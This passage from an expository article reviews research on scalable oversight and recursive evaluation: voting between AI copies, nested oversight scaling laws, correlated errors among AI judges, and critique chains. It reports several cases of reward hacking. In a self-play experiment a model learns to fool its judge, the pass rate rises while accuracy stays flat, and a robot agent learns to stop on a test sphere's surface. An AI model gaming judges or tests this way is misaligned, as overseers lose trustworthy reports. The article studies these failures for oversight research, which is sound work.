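The threshold between these outcomes can be estimated for small ε, where *q* is about 10ε and the vote fails with a probability of about 3 × (10ε)² = 300ε². This is less than ε only if ε is below 1/300, or about 0.33%. The exact equations give 0.35%. With a hundred calls per cycle, the threshold would be about a hundred times lower, because the vote's failure probability grows with the square of the number of calls.

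The timing of the vote also matters. If three agents vote on each of the ten calls before the answers are combined, the process still takes thirty calls, but a 1% failure rate falls to about 0.3% in the first cycle and keeps falling afterwards. Voting works much better while errors are still rare than after they have made whole answers wrong. Christiano's code put the vote before the combining step.

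In his version of the vote, three agents talk for a while, each proposes an action, and each then approves or rejects the proposals. If one agent is working against the others, choosing a proposal at random would leave the failure rate unchanged. To reduce it, the good agents need to recognise good proposals at least slightly better than chance.

For a cycle of ten calls to have a failure rate below ε, the two good agents would have to stop a lone bad one about 97% of the time, so doing slightly better than chance isn't enough. Let *w* be the probability that a lone bad agent gets its proposal chosen. One of the three agents is bad with probability of about 3ε, so the failure rate after the vote is about 3*w*ε. Combining ten calls raises this to about 30*w*ε, which is lower than ε only if *w* is below 1/30.

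Christiano gave three reasons why this is harder than ordinary redundant computing.

For voting to reduce errors, good agents must be able to agree. That can be difficult for a request for advice, which, unlike a sum, may have many right answers. Christiano imagined 99 good answers and one bad one, with agents that can't tell which are good. Three agents would probably propose three different answers, and voting couldn't reduce the failure rate below 1%. Long tasks make agreement even harder, because an agent may choose its first action as part of a plan that the others don't know how to finish. The group would need a shared plan that any of them could continue.

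The agents must also have similar abilities. Two people could outvote a third who was trying to mislead them, but they might not manage it against a far more capable AI. A clever agent could also shift the choice between two honest proposals towards the one with a flaw the others couldn't see.

Finally, discussion leaves each agent less time to think, so voting may make the group more reliable but less capable. Christiano hoped that further amplification would more than make up for the lost ability without bringing back all the errors that voting had removed. He thought this plausible but uncertain, and warned that if it didn't work, cascading failures could be fatal to the approach.

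Voting can also make a bad answer more likely. If each agent has a 60% chance of failing on some question, a majority of three fails on it 65% of the time. An average failure rate of 0.1% offers little protection if someone can find the few questions on which the agents usually fail. Christiano treated this as a separate problem, which he called security amplification.

### Von Neumann's unreliable components

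John von Neumann had studied a similar problem for early computers. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), he asked how a machine could work reliably when any of its parts might fail. One of his methods sends three copies of a signal into a device that outputs the majority value. The device itself gives the wrong output with probability ε. If each incoming copy is wrong with probability η, the output is wrong with probability

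η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If ε is below 1/6, a signal that starts out nearly clean can pass through any number of these devices and stay mostly correct. If ε is above 1/6, the signal gradually becomes no better than a coin toss.

This threshold is about fifty times higher than Christiano's because von Neumann's device only has to preserve a yes-or-no signal, while Christiano's cycle combines ten calls between votes. Von Neumann also accounted for mistakes in counting the votes, which Christiano's simple arithmetic leaves out. With devices that fail 1% of the time, the error rate settles at about 1.03%, and it can't fall below the 1% added by the last device. Similarly, a person who misreads 5% of the debates between assistants will limit the reliability of the result, even if the assistants almost never fail.

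### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed how much voting can achieve when its conditions hold. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The system handled each move separately, calling a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

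If an answer is right with probability *p* and competes with a single wrong alternative, a required lead of *k* votes gives the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

Without voting, a model that is 99.9% accurate per call has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. If each move is put to a vote until one option leads by three, the chance rises to about 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only a few more votes per step. The system solved the puzzle without an error.

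Errors weren't fully independent even here. Based on average error rates, Meyerson and colleagues expected at most one or two moves where the first two answers were both wrong. They found many more when they allowed long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Long or badly formatted answers often came from reasoning that had gone wrong, and discarding them removed some of the shared errors.

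The puzzle suits voting unusually well because Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the correct strategy in every call, and each move had one right answer that a program could match exactly. An evaluator who asks for a plan's worst weakness has neither advantage. Two good critiques may identify different weaknesses, and the split into smaller questions may be wrong.

### Möhn's experiments with a failing overseer

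Training may also reduce random failures, as voting between copies does. Christiano noted that reinforcement learning already provides some protection. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and an overseer gives the wrong reward 1% of the time, the average reward for an action changes by at most 0.01. A model that maximises the average reward should still avoid very bad actions.

To test when amplification and distillation raise or lower the failure rate, Richard Möhn adapted the code from Christiano and colleagues' puzzle experiments, made the overseer fail, and trained a very small model on easy tasks. The model became more reliable than the amplified overseer it was copying. This fits the finding that a student can average out its teacher's random mistakes.

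The other results add little on this question. Some confirmed how the code worked, and set-up mistakes made others useless. Möhn had planned to move on to reinforcement learning but left alignment research in 2020, having published only these first small experiments. They show that failures need not grow at every step, but not whether training could keep up with failures over many generations, or when the overseer's failures follow a pattern.

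### Dividing a capability gap into steps

The inductive argument for recursive evaluation relies on small steps, but smaller steps mean more generations, and each one can fail. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, worked out this tradeoff for what they call nested scalable oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model that oversees the next.

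They treat each step as a game between an evaluator and a model trying to get past it. Both have Elo ratings, the system that chess players use to compare their strength. If the evaluator's rating is *E*_G and the other model's is *E*_H, the evaluator wins with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400))

Equal players each win half the time, and a player 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. Every step must succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the evaluators' chances at each step.

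A model's rating in a particular game can differ from its general ability. Suppose the final model is 800 points ahead of the first evaluator in general ability, but only 400 points ahead in the game. Suppose also that each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. The game then favours the evaluator, who would have a 400-point advantage over a model of equal general ability. Dividing the 800 points into *n* equal steps makes the difference in the game 800/*n* − 400 at every step, so

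P(success) = (1 / (1 + 10^(2/*n* − 1)))^*n*

| Number of steps | General gap per step | Success at each step | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |
| 20 | 40 | 89% | 9% |

Four steps are best. Taking twenty is as risky as trying to cover the whole gap at once.

This is a problem for the inductive argument, because small steps make the chain safe only if the chance of failure at each step shrinks faster than the step itself. In the Elo model, however small the steps become, the chance of success at each one never rises above 91%, which is the evaluator's chance against a model of equal ability.

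Other games have different best strategies. If the game gives neither side an advantage at equal ability, one step is best, because every extra step adds another contest that the evaluator is likely to lose. If the game strongly favours the evaluator, extra steps help, and the best step size is about 174 points of general ability.

Engels and colleagues then had language models play four games and measured how skill in each role changed with general ability. They used these results to estimate the chance of success for a final model 400 points ahead of the first evaluator, with the best number of steps for each game:

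| Game | Estimated overall success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a social deduction game | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, a code-review game | 10.0% |
| Wargames, a simulated conflict at an AI company | 9.4% |

Debate's result is much weaker than it looks in this comparison, because a judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time, while guessing almost never wins in the other three games. All the estimates fall further as the gap widens.

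The debate results are more encouraging, because more capable judges did better while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. Designers could look for other games in which extra ability helps the evaluator more than the model under review. In the code-review game, extra ability helped the model under review more, although stronger models won more often mainly because more of their programs worked.

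The estimates are weak evidence about the risk from a future system. Engels and colleagues used models available in 2025, told them to play an opposing role, and measured their general ability by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They tested only single rounds of oversight and calculated the results for longer chains. No model in the experiment trained another model that then became the next evaluator.

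They also acknowledged that real steps may depend on one another in ways that make errors grow or shrink. In the four-step example, a 76% chance of success at each step is compatible with an overall chance anywhere from 4% to 76%. The overall chance would be higher if successive evaluators succeed and fail together because they come from the same model family, and lower if they pass one another's tests only by specialising in different problems.

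Multiplying the success rates also assumes that developers get only one attempt at each step. Suppose they notice half of the failures and retrain the model each time they do, with the same chance of success as before. The success rate per step then rises from 76% to 86%, and the overall rate for four steps from 33% to about 56%. This gain depends on developers being able to notice failures, which is least likely if the model under review is trying to hide them. Later papers cite Engels and colleagues, but none seems to have tested their predictions on a real chain of models.

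## Whether successive evaluators make the same mistakes

Adding evaluators improves a verdict only if they tend to go wrong on different items. A *shared error* is a mistake that several evaluators make on the same items, so comparing their verdicts doesn't reveal it. Recursive evaluation is prone to shared errors because each assistant has learned partly from verdicts that an earlier assistant helped produce. Bowkis and colleagues' ten papers have the same weakness because they all rest on one theory.

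Let *m* be the number of judges, and ρ the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err together. If one judge's error has variance σ², the average error of *m* equally accurate judges has variance σ²(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)/*m*. For *n* independent judges, it would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judges the panel is worth:

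*n* = *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Ten judges with an error correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent judges. A hundred are worth 1.98, and adding more judges never raises the figure above two.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) credits the formula to Kish's work from 1965. The formula describes averaged errors, so it can't predict exactly how often a majority vote will be right. For example, nine judges might each be right 80% of the time, all copying one verdict on half of the items and judging independently on the other half. Their error correlation would be 0.5, and the majority would be right about 89% of the time, compared with 98% for nine independent judges. Adding more such judges could raise the 89% to at most 90%, because a majority vote can't correct a verdict they all copy.

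### What a panel of AI judges is worth

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied the formula to AI judges picking the better of two answers. Three other 2026 papers report similar calculations. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* covers judges labelling how statements relate to each other, *SynthAVE* covers judges checking product data for online shops, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* covers models making rough numerical estimates.

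| Panel | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Ten judges built from five small open models, picking the better answer | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, picking the better answer | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine judges, labelling statements | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 judge configurations, checking product data | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| 30 estimates from different small models | 0.59 | 1.7 |

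People's forecasting errors seem to be less correlated than those of AI models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. At those correlations, ten models would be equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters, and ten people to between 2.7 and 5.3.

A panel can still outperform each of its members, as the one in *SynthAVE* did. But on the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. When models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so the vote often favoured it.

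Unanimous mistakes are the most dangerous kind because no disagreement prompts a further check. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong together on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on less than one item in the whole test. The average correlation understates this risk. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 frontier models all failed on 3.3% of a mixed set of questions, about thirty times the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from their average correlation. The discrepancy remained with only one model per provider.

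### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are with a score called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The similarity score compares how often two models agree with how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. It counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

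*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer. They did so 60% of the time on a leaderboard with 71 models, compared with 33% by chance, and 42% of the time on another with 349 models, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and, where they knew it, architecture.

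Newer models fit this trend. The three frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested were right 92% of the time on the RewardBench benchmark, with an error correlation of 0.56. Five small open models were right 66% of the time, with a correlation of 0.20.

Faulty answer keys could produce part of this trend. Suppose 4% of the labels on a two-choice test are wrong, and several judges are truly right 95% of the time, with independent errors. On the mislabelled items, nearly all the judges will give the correct answer and be marked wrong. This alone gives their measured errors a correlation of about 0.40. For judges that are right only 65% of the time, the same bad labels produce a correlation of less than 0.02.

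Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of bad labels by flipping up to 10% of them at random, and the correlation barely changed. But they report this test for the ten weaker judges, where one would expect little effect. On a second dataset of safety preferences, the frontier judges matched the labels only 71% of the time and had a correlation of 0.60. Either many of those labels are unreliable, or the judges share a standard that differs from the labellers' and that a recursive chain would pass on.

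Similar errors also distort how models grade one another. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B judge free-text answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, though on multiple-choice versions of the same questions the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges in the study favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

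Kim and colleagues report that a judge weaker than the model it grades accepts wrong answers it would have given itself and can't give credit for right answers to questions it gets wrong. Training on such verdicts could teach the stronger model to copy the judge's mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that in weak-to-strong training, students gained more on tasks where their errors differed more from their teacher's. This relationship became much weaker once they adjusted for the accuracy gap between student and teacher, and they didn't establish that the difference in errors caused the gain.

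### When the auditor has the judge's bias

A developer who trains a model on an AI judge's scores may use a second grader to check whether the model really improved. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* gives a formula for what happens if both graders lean the same way. Let *b* be the development judge's bias in favour of a given model, for example because the model writes long and confident answers. Let λ be the share of that bias that the auditing judge also has. Then, on average,

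measured gain − true gain = λ × (*b* after training − *b* before training)

The audit is fair if λ is 0 and repeats the development judge's bias in full if λ is 1. Suppose training improves a model by 2 points and raises the judge's bias by 10 points. An auditor with a λ of 0.5 will report a gain of 7 points.

Giving the auditor new tasks doesn't help with this, because the bias comes with the grader. New tasks solve a different problem, which the paper illustrates with a *null loop*. Imagine a system that tries 99 changes to itself, none of which makes it any better or worse, and keeps a change whenever its test score beats the current one. Scores contain some luck, so the system will on average accept

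1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

useless changes. Its score will rise by about 2.5 standard deviations of the test's random error. If that error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the system will appear to improve by 5 points. An audit on tasks that played no part in choosing the changes would show an average gain of zero, provided the grader isn't biased. The calculation assumes that each score's error is independent. If all the scores had exactly the same error, the system would accept no changes.

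### Zhou's self-play experiment

The self-play experiment recounted in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* comes from Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026). Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote four answers to each problem in a set of school mathematics problems. The same model then judged each answer without seeing the correct one, and Zhou trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. After two rounds, Zhou tested it on 1,319 new problems, using an answer key that neither the model nor the judge ever saw. Averaged over three runs, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

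Zhou turned off the model's extended reasoning to keep its accuracy low. The gap between the pass rate and true accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so a model that is usually right can't inflate its pass rate as much. With reasoning turned on, accuracy was 76% to 88% and the gap was 9 to 13 points. To check that the judge's rewards caused the inflation, Zhou trained a model on the correct answers instead. The judge's scores didn't become inflated, and accuracy rose by 3 points.

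The model had learned to fool other judges as well, although they had no part in its training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Rise relative to the model's own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, all three accepting | 44% | 55% | 0.45 |

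The last column is a rough estimate of λ for each judge. It is lower for judges from other families, but well above zero.

Even if the three judges had made their errors independently, at the same individual rates, the unanimous panel would still have accepted 47% of the wrong answers. So most of the panel's errors came from training that made every judge easier to fool. The correlation formula doesn't account for this effect because it takes the judges' error rates as given. When Zhou trained a model against all three judges at once, the share of its wrong answers that they all accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, also became easier to fool.

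The judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when it was told to solve the problem itself before scoring. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, it accepted only 1.2%. The judge could solve about 93% of these problems, but seeing a finished answer had biased its scoring. In a further test, Zhou trained the model with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, and the inflation didn't occur.

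The fix works only when the judge can do the task and a program can match the answers. On programming problems, the smallest judge (1.7 billion parameters) did slightly worse when it wrote its own solution first, because most of its solutions were wrong. Recursive evaluation is meant for work that the judge can't do alone, so the fix covers only the easier parts of that work. Zhou leaves open-ended work for future research and suggests that judges might commit to a marking scheme or a set of tests in advance.

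The effect doesn't always occur. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, the pass rate became inflated in three of five runs and stayed roughly level or fell in the other two.

### How self-improvement studies check their gains

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* also includes a census of 114 studies of self-improving AI systems, 90 of which describe their own system as recursively self-improving. Among those 90:

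- 60% tested the final system on tasks that had played no part in choosing changes.
- 22% repeated the whole improvement process and audited at least two of the runs.
- 26 studies claimed that the improvement procedure itself had got better, but only four of them compared an earlier and a later procedure from the same starting point with the same budget.

Independent graders were scarcest in studies of open-ended work, where they matter most. Of the 25 studies with at least some open-ended work, one relied on human raters alone, four on model judges alone and 15 on a mixture. The other five had no audit beyond the tasks used in development. The census describes one system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, whose own grader was part of the panel that scored its proofs. With that grader excluded, the system's proof-writer scored 4.03, about the same as the 4.08 for a human-designed version.

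The AI assistant that did the census's first round of classification was also a lenient judge. A person independently classified a random sample of 30 studies and disagreed with the assistant on 177 of 900 entries. A third reader, who didn't know which entries came from the AI, sided with the person on 174 of them. In the 29 sampled studies that remained in the census, the assistant had classified 66% as testing on untouched tasks, while the corrected figure was 41%. The researchers revised their rules and reclassified the other studies, again with AI help, but they think the 60% is probably still too high. The share was 45% among the sampled studies that called their systems recursively self-improving.

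### Preferring one's own work

A judge is especially likely to miss flaws in work it produced itself. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests in which AI models do tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research, and staff hold them to the standard they expect of people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met that standard. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

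*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) lists several possible reasons for self-preference. A model's own output may really be better, though that can't explain Epoch's result. The model may also favour familiar text, or write in a style it rates highly and then reward that style. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability didn't reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

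But Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found little or no self-preference when four models revised texts to meet requirements that can be checked objectively. Clear requirements may leave less room for taste. If so, self-preference would be worst on the open-ended work that recursive evaluation is supposed to handle.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

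Related models can also come to share a trait that nobody can see in the training data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats, have it continue sequences of numbers, and then train a student model on those numbers. The student sometimes starts naming cats as its favourite animal.

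A chain of evaluators could pass on a habit such as leniency in the same way, and people who checked the training data for biased verdicts would not find any.

Cloud and colleagues didn't observe the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models. They found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and also showed it in a small Qwen model, and other researchers reproduced it in a small Gemma model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by adjusting a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, a company that retrains the whole model may face less risk from the effect. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

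### Finding evaluators that err differently

The evidence that using judges from different model families helps is mixed. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. But on RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation among three Gemini models (0.40) as among frontier models from different companies (0.42). *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's deviations on 62 tasks, though the deviations of most other frontier models were closely correlated.

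In Hossain and colleagues' tests, mixing strong and weak judges made their errors more independent than mixing companies did. The errors of frontier models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to a panel of six frontier models made it equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. The mixed panel wasn't always more accurate, however. On RewardBench, its majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%. On the safety dataset, where the frontier judges were much less accurate, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% to 68.0%.

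Executable tests are a stronger remedy, because a program that doesn't run fails however plausible it looks. But tests can have loopholes. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* describes a robotics project that accepted a new skill only after it had passed repeated trials, including some in new scenes. After 123 rounds, the robot still hadn't succeeded at the target task. The test counted an attempt as reaching its target if it ended anywhere within a sphere around it, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface.

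Estimating λ requires a grader whose errors are unrelated to the judge's bias, and for open-ended work, human reference labels may be the only practical way to get one. A small set of labels can reveal only a large bias, because with 100 labels, a judge's measured error rate of 20% has a standard error of 4 percentage points. The labels must also cover work produced after training, since a judge that was accurate on earlier work may have become easy to fool, as Zhou's judge did.

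Human labels don't guarantee independence either. Zhou cites earlier research in which people, like the models trained on their preferences, sometimes chose convincing answers over correct ones. Labels are therefore most useful when labelers can check the answer independently, such as by solving the problem before they see the model's answer.

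## Whether judging a critique is easier than judging the work

An objection to a proof is usually about a particular step, so someone judging only the objection can skip most of the proof. A reply to the objection may narrow the question further. These exchanges form a chain of levels: a response to a question, a critique of the response, a critique of the critique, and so on. If each level is easier to judge than the one before, people could supervise work they don't understand by judging only the last exchange.

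The logical formulas that Leike and colleagues used for levels of criticism suggest why this might work. Let φ(*x*, *y*, *z*) mean that a person still sees *y* as a serious flaw in plan *x* after hearing the rebuttal *z*. Then the plan is bad if

∃*y* ∀*z* φ(*x*, *y*, *z*)

The formula means that there is a flaw no rebuttal removes. The plan's author has to avoid every such flaw, the critic has to find one, and the rebutter has to answer only the one the critic named. Each participant therefore has less to search through than the one before. But the formula assumes that they all find the best move available. If the critic overlooks the flaw, everyone later in the chain argues about something else.

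### People judging people

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* with 32 people who had bachelor's degrees, most of them experienced data annotators. The participants worked on five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions: school mathematics, English reading, Chinese reading, civil-service reasoning and picture puzzles. For each question, some participants gave a response and explained their reasoning. Others read two responses and wrote a critique of them. Others read both responses and two critiques, then wrote a critique of the critiques. Mathematics and English also had a third level of critique.

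Every critique included the critic's own answer to the question, and accuracy refers to that answer. Critics could side with one response, accept both or reject both.

A third-level critic has six earlier pieces of work to read, so one would expect better answers even if critiques were no easier to judge than the work itself. Wen and colleagues therefore compared each level with a majority vote that took about the same effort. A third-level critique counts as seven pieces of work, including the critique itself. The same effort could produce seven plain responses, two responses and five critiques of them, or three second-level critiques and the four pieces they build on.

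| Level | Mathematics, average accuracy | Mathematics, equal-effort vote | English, average accuracy | English, equal-effort vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 66% | 86% | 49% | 57% |
| Critique | 83% | 88% | 58% | 63% |
| Critique of critiques | 91% | 91% | 61% | 63% |
| Third-level critique | 94% | – | 67% | – |

Accuracy rose at every level, but the last step in mathematics only raised the number of correct answers from 58 to 60. Voting over seven plain responses, without any critiques, achieved about 70% of the total gain in mathematics but less than half of the total gain in English.

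The other three tasks stopped at the second level. Averaged over all five tasks, a critique of critiques beat an equal-effort vote over first-level critiques by 1.6 percentage points, or one question in 64. On Chinese reading, the two methods tied.

The participants also grew more confident at higher levels, and on most tasks they worked faster. Chinese reading questions took 18 minutes at the first stage and 10 at the last, though mathematics questions took about 15 throughout. This might mean that the work was easier, or that people deferred to what they had read. They didn't simply follow the majority, since choosing the most common answer in the earlier work would have scored 88% in mathematics at the third level, where people scored 94%.

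### People judging AI critiques

For a test closer to the real problem, Wen and colleagues chose harder mathematics and English questions, on which two Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba did better than the participants. A model wrote the responses, the critiques and the critiques of critiques, and a person judged only the last of these. The table gives the share of questions people got right:

| Task and model | Person alone | Judging responses | Judging critiques | Judging critiques of critiques |
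|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B model | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Mathematics, 72B model | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, 7B model | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
| English, 72B model | 34% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

In three of the four settings, people did worse at the third level than at the second, but only by one to three questions. In the fourth, they got five more questions right, so these results don't establish that a third level does harm. Average accuracy rose from 62% to 64% at the second level and stayed there at the third.

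People did much better when they could see the model's work than when they worked alone, but they improved on it only slightly. At the first two levels, they were about 5 points more accurate than the AI output they were judging, and at the third they were about 2 points more accurate. In two of the twelve comparisons, they were less accurate than the output.

The selection of questions may also make the method look better than it is. Wen and colleagues removed every question that a model always got right or always got wrong, because identical outputs would leave nothing to compare. This excluded the questions where oversight matters most, which are those a model always gets wrong.

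### When both inputs are wrong

Wen and colleagues also had models run the whole chain by themselves. Across most of the models and datasets, critiques at any level did little or no better than the original responses. The team looked more closely at two models from 2024, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B, on questions that each model got right sometimes but less than 70% of the time. From response to third-level critique, accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 23% to 27% for Gemma and from 32% to 36% for Qwen. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, both models gained 12 to 13 points overall, but all of the gain came from the first critique, and accuracy fell slightly at later levels.

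What a critic could achieve depended mostly on the two pieces of work it received. These are the shares of critiques that reached the right answer:

| Input | Gemma, first level | Gemma, third level | Qwen, first level | Qwen, third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 93% | 98% | 99% |
| One right, one wrong | 42% | 51% | 56% | 52% |
| Both wrong | 14% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

When the inputs disagreed, the models did about as well as if they had picked one at random. When both inputs were wrong, Qwen almost never found the correct answer. Gemma occasionally did at lower levels, but much less often at higher ones.

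These figures connect the chain of critiques to the problem of shared errors. Suppose two Qwen responses are each right 60% of the time and err independently. Using the first-level rates, the critique will be right with probability

0.36 × 0.98 + 0.48 × 0.56 + 0.16 × 0.01 ≈ 0.62

So one level adds about 2 points. If the two responses are always right or wrong together, the result is about 59%, and the critique adds nothing. Newer models are better critics, but if the same model were used at every level of a chain, the paired inputs would still tend to be wrong together.

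### Teaching a model to check critiques

Wen and colleagues used models without training them for the task. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to judge critiques of mathematical proofs. They began with a verifier, which reads a proof, lists its problems and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. If an expert gave the proof a score *s* and the verifier gives *s*′, the verifier's reward is

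1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

This leaves a loophole. If the expert scored a bad proof 0, the verifier earns the full reward for also scoring it 0, even when the flaw it describes doesn't exist.

Shao and colleagues had experts rate a sample of the verifier's analyses, then trained a second model to predict those ratings. This *meta-verifier* checks whether the reported flaws are real and whether they justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with an invented flaw could earn nothing. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before.

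The 0.96 is less impressive than it sounds because it is the meta-verifier's own rating, and the verifier was trained to raise the meta-verifier's ratings. Zhou's self-play experiment showed that such a score can rise a long way without any real improvement. However, DeepSeek's meta-verifier, unlike Zhou's judge, learned from expert ratings.

Shao and colleagues argue that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and that models need fewer examples to learn it. They relied on this to label new proofs automatically:

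1. The verifier analyses each proof several times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a flaw, several meta-verifications vote on whether it is real.
3. If enough of the harshest analyses survive the vote, the proof gets their score.
4. If no reported flaw survives, the proof gets full marks. Unclear cases go to experts or out of the dataset.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks. The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, as graded by human experts. So several rounds of training on partly automatic judgements can produce very good mathematics.

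The procedure's weak point is its rule that a proof gets full marks when no flaw is confirmed. If the verifier never detects a certain kind of flaw, proofs with only such flaws get full marks no matter how many times it checks them, and the next verifier is trained on those labels. The meta-verifier can't correct this because it checks only the flaws that an analysis has reported.

*ScalePRM* (2025) also has a model criticise step-by-step checks of mathematical solutions without reference answers. It instructs the critic to consider how it would check each step before relying on the original check. That may not be enough, since a similar instruction didn't stop Zhou's judge from accepting most wrong answers.

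### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A verifier's invented flaws would matter little if they were rare. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models reject an invalid proof for the wrong reason, using 888 AI-written proofs of university-level theorems. Experts marked each proof as valid or invalid, located its errors and separated fatal errors from easily repaired ones. Models then judged the same proofs.

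| Model | Accepts valid proofs | Rejects invalid proofs | Rejects invalid proofs for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 79% | 73% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 71% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 38% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95% | 39% | 32% |

The score on invalid proofs fell by an average of 12.3 points across eleven model configurations when the reasons for rejecting them counted too. A careful judge at the next level will dismiss a wrong objection, and may then approve a proof that really was invalid. Judging critiques well can therefore make the final verdict worse if the critiques are bad enough.

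Kong and colleagues graded the models' reasons with gpt-oss-120b, which was the weakest of the four models in the table at rejecting invalid proofs for sound reasons. When it had the expert's analysis to compare with, its grades agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time. The two tasks use different measures, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast is large. Judging a critique was easy for this model when it had an expert's answer, which DeepSeek's meta-verifier has to work without.

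Kong and colleagues then trained their own verifier on about 2,000 expert annotations and some repaired proofs, using the same grading as the reward. The final system accepts a proof only if eight separate passes all accept it. On held-out proofs, it was clearly better than GPT-5.5 at telling valid proofs from invalid ones.

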